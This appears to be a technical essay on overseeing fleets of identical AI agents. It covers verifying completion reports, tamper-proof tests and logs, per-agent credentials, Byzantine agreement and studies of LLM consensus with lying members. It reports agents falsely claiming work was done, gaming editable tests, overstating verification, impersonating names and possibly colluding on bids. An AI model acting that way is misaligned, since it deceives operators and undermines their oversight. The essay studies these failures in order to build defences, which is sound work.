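Suppose a fleet has 200 tasks. Its agents complete 180 and report 10 of the other 20 as done. The harness closes 190 tasks, 10 of which (5.3%) are unfinished, and returns the remaining 10 to the pool.

The harness now checks all 190 closed tasks. The check catches 80% of false reports and wrongly rejects 5% of good work:

| | Check accepts | Check sends back |
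|---|---|---|
| 180 finished tasks | 171 | 9 |
| 10 unfinished tasks | 2 | 8 |

The check reduces the share of accepted tasks that are unfinished from 5.3% to 1.2%, but more than half of the tasks it sends back were finished. If agents redo all of those, the fleet does nine tasks twice to prevent eight false completions. Leaving aside the resources the check itself uses, this is worthwhile if an undetected false completion does more harm than about 1.1 needless repeats. It usually does if other agents build on the result. The harness can reduce the waste by returning each task with the specific objection, so that the agent can answer with evidence instead of starting again.

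Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the sound ones. If those rates applied to whole tasks, it would miss about one false report and send back about four good tasks.

But these rates are for single claims, and the reports in the test had nearly six checkable claims each. If false alarms were independent, about 12% of fully accurate reports would be flagged at least once. Rejecting every flagged report would then send back about 22 of the 180 finished tasks. The harness could avoid many of these rejections by acting only on flagged claims that affect its next decision, such as whether the tests passed or where the agent delivered the code.

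### Tests and records outside the agent's control

An agent that can edit its tests can make them pass without completing the work. The harness should therefore store the acceptance tests where the agent cannot change them and run them itself, so that it does not have to rely on the agent's report that they passed.

An agent can pass its tests and still fail to deliver its work. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to a different branch from the one the pull request used. Checks should also cover delivery, for example by fetching the result from where the next agent will look for it.

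The harness can also compare reports with the record of tool calls that it keeps for recovery. If an agent claims to have read 60 files and the record shows 41, the harness can detect the discrepancy without any judgement. *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* describes a similar procedure, which collects each statement that an agent makes about what it did or verified and then looks for the supporting action. The procedure also checks for errors that appear in a tool's output but not in the agent's summary. The record must include subagents' tool calls, and agents must not be able to alter the record.

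Harness records are better at disproving claims about actions than at confirming claims about results, because a record can show that an action took place without showing that it achieved anything. One agent ran a code-checking tool but kept only the line of output that gave the number of files checked (236) and fixes applied (none). The agent reported "All clean", but the tool can print that line even when it finds errors. In the file reviews, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file had read less than half of the lines.

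### When the checker is another copy

Some work has no fixed test, so another agent has to judge it. A checker that runs on the same model as the worker can share its errors, just as identical voters can. For example, if a brief asks for a report on "all active customers" and the worker leaves out those on free accounts, a copy that reads the same brief may interpret "active" the same way and approve the work.

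Copies may also accept the same weak evidence. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Another copy might well draw the same conclusion from the same test.

This limits the value of a second check. In the example with 200 tasks, two false reports passed the first check. A second check with the same error rates but independent errors would leave 0.4 false reports on average, but would also send back eight or nine more good tasks. A copy that made exactly the same judgements as the first checker would miss both false reports.

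A checker may also favour a report because it resembles what the checker would have written. This bias differs from a shared error because the checker might reject the same work if it were reported in another style. Removing the worker's name and showing the evidence before the report may reduce the bias, but neither step corrects a shared misunderstanding of the task.

Advani tested whether language models, acting as judges, could identify false claims of success in customer-service transcripts. The score was the chance that a judge would rate a false success as more suspicious than a real one, so guessing would give 0.5. None of the five models scored above 0.65 with any of the several sets of instructions tested. Confident closing messages made the judges more likely to rate the task as complete, but removing those messages did not solve the problem. A simple program that counted words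 and pairs of words scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. That data consisted of labelled examples from the same benchmark, so the operators of a fleet doing different work would have to train their own program.

The judges in that test were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. FaithDetector's better result suggests that a strong model can check reports well if it has the full record and precise instructions. When Yang and colleagues simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, while FaithDetector caught 87%.

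The low rate of false success on telecom tasks suggests that letting the checker examine the result directly could also help. A checker that opens the website or runs the program can find evidence that the worker never collected, which a checker reading only the worker's transcript would miss. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways, so Advani calls for tests in more settings before attributing the whole difference to independent checking.

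### Trial tasks and truthful bids

When an agent reports that it can take a role, it has not yet produced any work to check, so the harness can first give it a trial task with a known answer. For a code reviewer, this might be a small change with a planted bug. The trial should use the same tools and permissions as the real role, since an agent may be able to review code but have an expired password.

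Because the agents are identical, the operator can test the model's skill once for each version and apply the result to every copy. Each agent then needs only a short test of its own access, budget and current instructions. But passing a few trials is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails one task in ten still has a 12% chance of passing 20 in a row, and it may behave differently if it recognises the trial as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in the company's own evaluations does not establish reliability across settings.

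Auctions depend on a different kind of report, the agent's estimate of what a task will cost it. Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, first published in 1999, studied how to divide tasks among agents that may lie about this. In the simplest arrangement, each task goes to the lowest bidder, and the winner receives credit equal to the second-lowest bid. Suppose agent A needs 12 minutes for a task. The table gives its credit minus its actual cost:

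| A's bid | Lowest rival bid is 15 | Lowest rival bid is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | +3 | −2 |
| 12 minutes (true) | +3 | 0 |
| 16 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The truthful bid is at least as good as the others in both columns, and this holds for any rival bid. A's bid determines whether it wins but not how much credit it gets. A can win a task that costs more than the credit if it bids too low, or lose a profitable one if it bids too high.

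The rule does not ensure that the winner will finish. If agents differ in how likely they are to fail, the lowest bid may come from an unreliable one, so the credit also has to depend on completed work. The rule also does not spread the work evenly. An agent that is slightly faster at every task could win them all and leave the others idle. Nisan and Ronen also analysed systems with verification, in which the payment can depend on how long the work actually took. A harness can measure that time, but their optimal method for assigning the tasks takes too much computation to be practical for large jobs.

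This assumes that bidders want credit. For many language-model agents, credit has no effect on what happens to them, so the rule gives them no reason to bid truthfully, though they may have no reason to lie either. The rule also cannot correct an honest bid from an agent that estimates its own costs badly.

Credit could matter to agents if it gave them more running time, if developers used it as a reward in training, or if the agents belonged to competing companies. The agent that misreported values in the simulated game shows that a language model can exploit a system that rewards false reports. Giving agents a stake may therefore make the bidding rule work as intended but also give them a new reason to falsely report completion.

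Identical agents raise a further problem because the rule depends on bidders not coordinating. Copies that reason alike might all double their estimates without exchanging a message, and the winner would then receive twice the credit. When one operator owns the whole fleet, assigning tasks from the harness's own records of each agent's workload, remaining budget and past running times is simpler. An auction is more useful when the agents have information that the harness cannot measure.

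### Telling identical agents apart

The harness cannot identify a copy by its writing or abilities, since the others have the same ones. Names in messages are not reliable either, because a displayed name can easily become wrong even without an attacker, as it did when the agent in the simulated company renamed its account "Alex Turner". If 200 agents share one account, any of them can send a message as the coordinator or report that another has failed, and no one can tell from the record which one did it.

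The harness should therefore give each running copy its own credential, a secret key that proves which agent is making a request. The gateway that holds the coordinator's keys can also hold these credentials and label each message with its sender, so that agents never choose the name on their own messages. The gateway can then reject an agent's claim to have finished a task that it does not hold.

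Each running copy should have its own identity, separate from its role. Suppose agent 17 is the reviewer and agent 203 replaces it. Agent 203 takes over the reviewer's address and permissions but uses its own key. If they shared a key, cancelling it would cut off both agents, and an operator who found a bad approval could not tell which agent had given it.

If the harness restores agent 17 from a checkpoint while the original is still running, two agents will have the same memories and notes identifying them as agent 17. As with permissions, the harness should give each restored copy a new identity before it acts, rather than restore the one in the checkpoint. Identity also matters for voting, because rules such as 3f + 1 count members, and an agent with several identities could cast several votes.

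Separate credentials also limit the damage after the harness discovers a false report, because the harness can find every task that the same agent closed and check those first. It should then check similar tasks by other agents, because a weakness in the shared model could have led them to make the same false report. A valid credential proves only which agent sent a report, so the report can still be false.

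## Reaching agreement when some members are faulty or lie

A credential proves which agent sent a report, but the same agent may have told another member something different. Suppose one agent tells half the fleet that the coordinator is working and the other half that it has failed. Each half acts sensibly on what it heard, and the fleet ends up with two coordinators. To prevent this, the honest members need a procedure that leads them to the same decision no matter what the liars send.

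Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, worked out when such a procedure exists for computer processors. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the problem as a story about an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

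1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

If the commander is a traitor, the loyal lieutenants may obey any order, as long as they all obey the same one. In a fleet, the commander is any agent whose report the others rely on, and the lieutenants are the agents that receive it.

### Why one liar defeats three members

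Suppose agent M watches agent 12 and reports on it to agents A and B, which then compare what they heard. One of the three may be lying. A could face either of these cases:

| Liar | M's report to A | M's report to B | What B tells A that M reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | "12 has failed" | "12 has failed" | "12 is working" |
| M | "12 has failed" | "12 is working" | "12 is working" |

A receives the same two messages in both cases, so it has to make the same decision in both. The second condition requires A to accept M's report when B is the liar, because M is then honest. A therefore also accepts M's report when M is the liar. By the same reasoning, B has to accept what M told it. A then replaces agent 12 while B leaves it in its role, which breaks the first condition.

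Asking more questions does not help, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three members, even with unlimited rounds of messages. In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport wrote that people had generally assumed a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

Adding a fourth member, C, solves the problem. M reports to A, B and C, and each tells the other two what it heard. Each then holds three versions of the report and accepts the majority version. If C is the liar, A and B each hold two true versions and at most one false one. If M is the liar, A, B and C are all honest and hold the same three versions, so they reach the same result. If there is no majority, they all use a default set in advance, such as leaving agent 12 in its role.

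### How many members a group needs

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f liars. No procedure guarantees agreement among three agents when one of them may lie, and the limit for larger groups follows from this. If nine agents had a procedure that worked despite three liars, three agents could use it to withstand one liar by each simulating three of the nine.

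Crash faults require only 2f + 1 members because the groups that vote for any two decisions need less overlap. If up to f members may stay silent, the others cannot wait for more than n − f votes. Any two sets of n − f voters share at least n − 2f members. If members only crash, one shared member is enough to prevent two conflicting decisions, because it votes only once, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If members can lie, up to f of the shared members may vote both ways, as in the Raft example where one member voted for two candidates. The two sets must then share at least f + 1 members, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

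The original procedure also becomes expensive quickly. It takes f + 1 rounds, and the messages needed to share a single report multiply:

| Liars | Members needed | Rounds | Messages per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 3,609 |

Later protocols need far fewer messages, but it still makes sense for a fleet of 200 agents to run such a protocol on four or seven servers rather than among all the agents.

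Rough agreement requires as many members as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues proved that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another face the same limit. The limit also applies to members of a fleet that only need to agree roughly on when a lease expires.

The procedure depends on three assumptions about messages: they arrive unaltered, the receiver knows who sent them, and the receiver can tell when one is missing. Every member must also be able to reach every other directly. A gateway that labels each message with its sender satisfies the second assumption. Detecting a missing message is harder, because a slow agent can look like one that has sent nothing.

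The bound limits the number of faulty members, whatever caused their faults. If every copy shares an error, the procedure fails, just as a vote would.

### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. With signatures, three members can cope with one liar. B can no longer invent a report from M, because it cannot produce M's signature. If M signs two contradictory reports, A and B discover the lie when they compare them, and both use the default.

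Lamport and colleagues showed that signed reports let the honest members agree on what each member reported, however many members lie. Lamport's note on the earlier paper says that, with signatures, a group needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. The two results are compatible because the second applies when the group goes on to decide by majority vote, which requires the honest reports to outnumber the false ones.

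The signed procedure still depends on members noticing missing messages. Without a reliable time limit, members again have to act on n − f votes, and a liar can sign two conflicting votes and show each to a different set of members. Members could eventually detect the lie by comparing the signed votes, but perhaps only after both sets had acted. A group without reliable timeouts therefore needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

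### Agreeing on who has failed

Pease and colleagues point out that their procedure for agreeing on a value need not reveal which processors are faulty. For a fleet, the more important decisions are which members have failed and which agent now holds each role, so the members have to apply the procedure to their accusations against one another.

Suppose four monitors, P, Q, R and S, watch the other agents, and each monitor replaces an agent after counting two accusations against it. Agent 12 is slow, and only P suspects it. S lies to P and Q that agent 12 has failed, but tells R that the agent is working.

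| Monitor | Accusations it counts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| P | Its own and S's | Replaces agent 12 |
| Q | P's and S's | Replaces agent 12 |
| R | P's | Sends agent 12 more work |

If the monitors first run the four-member procedure on each vote, the honest monitors all record the same vote for S, so they either all replace agent 12 or all leave it alone. They can choose the successor by a fixed rule, such as picking the idle agent with the lowest number, and will all choose the same one if they have also agreed on the list of idle agents.

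A threshold of two guarantees that at least one honest monitor suspects the agent. That is weak protection here, because S and one mistaken monitor can remove a healthy agent. With a threshold of three, at least two honest monitors have to be mistaken for that to happen. S still cannot protect a crashed agent, because all three honest monitors will eventually accuse it. However, the replacement starts later, because it now has to wait for the slowest honest monitor.

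A fleet with one trusted database can avoid most of this. S writes a single vote in the database, every monitor reads the same entry, and ordinary software counts the votes. The operator needs a Byzantine protocol only if the database's servers might return false data, for example after a break-in, or if the agents belong to several companies that do not trust one another's servers.

### Language models that try to agree

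Researchers have also tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement by talking, without a protocol of this kind. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one number. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposal with a reason, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers, no matter which.

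The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in groups of 4, 8 and 16. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without liars succeeded.

| Runs without liars | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that liars might be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not told about liars | 75.4% |

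A short program would succeed every time under these conditions, because after one exchange all the members hold the same list of starting numbers and can pick the lowest. The warning about liars made groups less successful even though no members were lying, so an operator who adds such a warning to every agent's prompt may make agreement less likely.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four lying agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of liars. The success rate collapsed with just one liar. The groups mostly ran out of rounds before agreeing, and rarely settled on an invalid number. The liars were weaker than the theory allows, because each had to send the same message to every agent.

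Some of these failures may come from the stopping rule. With three liars, the game needs eight of eleven votes to stop, so one honest agent that isn't ready to stop can keep it going. The rule doesn't explain the collapse with one liar, when six of nine votes were enough. The test of success is also stricter than the classical conditions. If nine agents propose nine different numbers, no rule can be sure of avoiding the liar's number, because it looks like any other. This could explain failures in which the groups agreed on an invalid number, but those were rare.

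These results come from one family of small models and one set of instructions for the liars. Success in the AgentsNet elections varied widely between models, so stronger models may well do better here too.

### Removing extreme values

Anand and Pappas (June 2026) tested a similar game in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* with an even smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a number between 0 and 50 within a fixed number of rounds, while a varying number of liars pushed them towards high or low values. With 15 honest agents, the theoretical bound allows up to seven liars, because the total of 22 agents is 3 × 7 + 1. Groups often failed with far fewer liars. This does not contradict the theorem, which shows that a suitable procedure exists, because the agents were following a prompt instead of that procedure.

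Anand and Pappas then added a classical filter. Before an agent sees the others' numbers, ordinary software removes the f lowest and the f highest. Suppose two members of a group of seven may be lying, so f is 2, and an agent would have received 3, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 50. The software removes 3, 20, 24 and 50, and the agent sees 21, 22 and 23. If no more than f members lie, every remaining number falls within the range of the honest members' numbers.

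The filter brought almost every group to agreement. The table shows the share of ten trials that succeeded. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

| Temperature | Two liars, no filter | Two liars, filter | Four liars, no filter | Four liars, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

There were only ten trials per cell, and the unfiltered results vary a lot, but the gap is too large to be chance. Extra rounds did not reliably help groups without the filter. The filter also worked when the software overestimated the number of liars. All the groups agreed when the filter removed six values from each end, even though there were only four, two or no liars.

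The filter even worked with more liars than the bound allows, probably because these liars were easy to catch. Their instructions told them to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and nobody told them that the filter existed. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer liar could choose values within the range of the honest agents' values. In a second test, on a network in which agents could reach only some of the others, groups did well without the filter, and it added little.

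This method works only with values that can be put in order. It could help a fleet agree on a deadline or a budget, but it cannot choose a reviewer, because "agent 17" and "agent 23" have no meaningful middle value.

### Six malicious members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (November 2025) that groups of seven language-model agents still worked well with six malicious members. Under the classical bound, a group of seven can tolerate at most two liars. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a fully connected group collectively answered 90% of the questions correctly. The researchers attributed this to the models' scepticism towards wrong messages.

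The "malicious" members ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. They did not lie in the usual sense, since the prompts listed in the paper simply ask for a correct solution. The researchers chose ten questions that strong models tended to get right and weak ones did not. Even so, 44 of the agents' 70 first answers (62.86%) were right. The honest agent gave at most ten of those, so the six malicious members gave at least 34 right answers out of 60. Because the malicious members were right more than half the time, the experiment does not test the bound.

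Zheng and colleagues also proposed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, a separate program estimates each agent's confidence from the model's internal activity while it answers. In a test, the malicious agents ran on Llama 3 and the honest one on Llama 3.1, and only one in seven of the first answers was right. When the agents were fully connected, all of them ended with the right answer to all ten questions. When they were arranged in a star, with every message passing through a malicious agent at the centre, only two in seven agents did. The operator has to control all the models to take these measurements, and an outside agent could report a false confidence level.

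Even if the six members had been real liars, success would not have contradicted the theorem. In the proof for three members, A cannot tell the cases apart because its only evidence is what the others tell it. An agent with a mathematics problem can work out the answer itself, check the others' answers and ignore all six if they are wrong. It cannot check a claim such as "M told me that agent 12 has failed" in this way, because its only evidence of what M said is the messages.

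The classical conditions also concern agreement among honest members. With six liars in a group of seven, the one honest member has nobody to disagree with, so the problem is vacuous, as Lamport and colleagues note. An operator who wants a right answer has a different problem, because a majority vote returns a wrong answer if all six liars give it. A program that can check answers will instead accept the correct answer from the seventh member.

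The number of members a fleet needs therefore depends on what it can use to settle a question:

| How the fleet settles the question | Members needed for f faults |
|---|---|
| A program can check the result | f + 1 |
| Members may crash but do not lie | 2f + 1 |
| Members may lie, and trusted software counts their votes | 2f + 1 |
| Members may lie, and nobody trusted counts the votes | 3f + 1 |

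The top row assumes that an honest member produces a correct result, which identical agents may all fail to do on a hard task.

### Scoring other agents' answers

A method that trusts each agent's own statement of confidence fails against a liar that claims to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tests the method of Zheng and colleagues with a liar that sends a weak model's answers and always reports a confidence of 1.0. The paper also proposes an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent judges the others' answers for itself:

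1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. F is the number of unreliable neighbours it should be able to withstand.
4. It revises its answer with the help of the rest, and the process repeats.

The researchers ran both methods for six rounds in groups of seven agents on three mathematics tests, MATH, AIME and HMMT. The MATH and AIME groups had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest ones and one liar. The HMMT groups had four strong agents and three liars. The table shows how the strong agents' accuracy changed in fully connected groups.

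| Test | Strong agents' model | Trusting stated confidence | Each agent scores the answers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

Judging answers independently limited the damage, but in all three tests the strong agents finished slightly worse than they had started. On HMMT-25, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent working alone would have done better than the group. But on a larger set of 500 problems with small open models, the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

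Each agent makes one model call at the start and two in every round, so seven agents make 91 calls to answer one question. The method also relies on agents recognising good answers. An overconfident agent may give the right answers low scores and discard them. The experiments included only one kind of liar, which did not write persuasive arguments for its wrong answers or adapt to the scoring.

In DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, worker agents answer a question in parallel, and separate evaluator agents rate every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The evaluators then use an ordinary broadcast protocol so that they all have the same ratings. For each answer, software calculates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the ratings. A few extreme ratings move this point much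 less than they would move an average. The system selects the answer with the highest combined score.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. The researchers compared this with 64 for a system that accepts a leader's proposal if two-thirds of the members approve, and 50 for one that needs only a majority. They estimated those two scores without running the systems, by assuming that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third of the way down the list in one case and halfway down in the other. The evaluators also ran on models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, that were much stronger than those most of the workers used, so part of the gain may come from having better models choose.

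The researchers also added lying evaluators to eight honest ones on a single question. The liars gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six liars but the bad one with seven, even though the honest evaluators were still in the majority. The liars could change the result because the honest evaluators had disagreed. With one liar, the honest evaluators' scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100, and a wrong answer finished well ahead of it.

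### A shared ledger in robot swarms

Agreement is harder for robot swarms because they have no central database to count votes. One solution is a blockchain, a record that many members copy and extend by a common procedure, so that no single member can change an old entry unnoticed. In 2018, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo simulated a swarm that had to decide whether black or white tiles covered more of the floor. The robots recorded their votes on a blockchain, and a program stored on the blockchain combined the votes and excluded robots it identified as faulty. When the swarm contained faulty robots, this worked clearly better than an existing method that didn't use a blockchain.

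In 2023, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo tested a related method with up to 24 real robots, which estimated what share of the tiles was white. A robot had to stake tokens to submit a reading. The program rewarded readings close to the swarm's estimate, while robots that sent false ones lost their tokens and with them their influence. The ledger prevented robots from reporting different values to different neighbours.

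A fleet of language-model agents from several companies could use the same design, but it would have the same weakness. The program treats a reading as false when it differs from most of the others, so if most of the robots have the same badly calibrated sensor, the accurate robots lose their tokens. Identical agents that share a mistaken belief would likewise exclude the few members that were right.

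### Which decisions need a protocol

A deterministic protocol is better than discussion when every member has to act on the same answer and several answers would do equally well. Such decisions include which agent holds a role, which members the fleet has removed, whose lease is valid and whether a payment has gone out. Discussion adds little to these decisions and can fail. If language-model agents handled role handovers correctly 99% of the time, a fleet with four handovers an hour would still get about one wrong every day. But a protocol cannot check whether its inputs are sensible, so four honest servers can agree to give the reviewer's role to an agent that reviews badly.

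Agents' judgement is more useful when they can examine the evidence themselves, for example to decide whether a patch fixes a bug, a plan leaves something out or a coordinator's instructions make sense. A voting rule cannot answer these questions unless someone judges the content. Relying on judgement is also less risky if the harness can test the result before anything depends on it. But judging is slow and expensive, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

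Many decisions combine elements of each kind. When agents report a bad coordinator, for example, they could sign their complaints and attach evidence, and the software could replace the coordinator only once the complaints reach a set threshold. It could also require a sign of failure that doesn't depend on the agents' opinions, such as a drop in the number of tests passed since the coordinator took over.

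The hardest decisions, such as choosing between two designs for the same component, need judgement and can't be settled by a test. Agents can argue for either design, but they may never settle on one. The groups in the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues failed mostly because they never finished. The harness should set a deadline and a default before the discussion starts. If the agents have not agreed by then, the harness can keep the design already in use or ask a person to choose.
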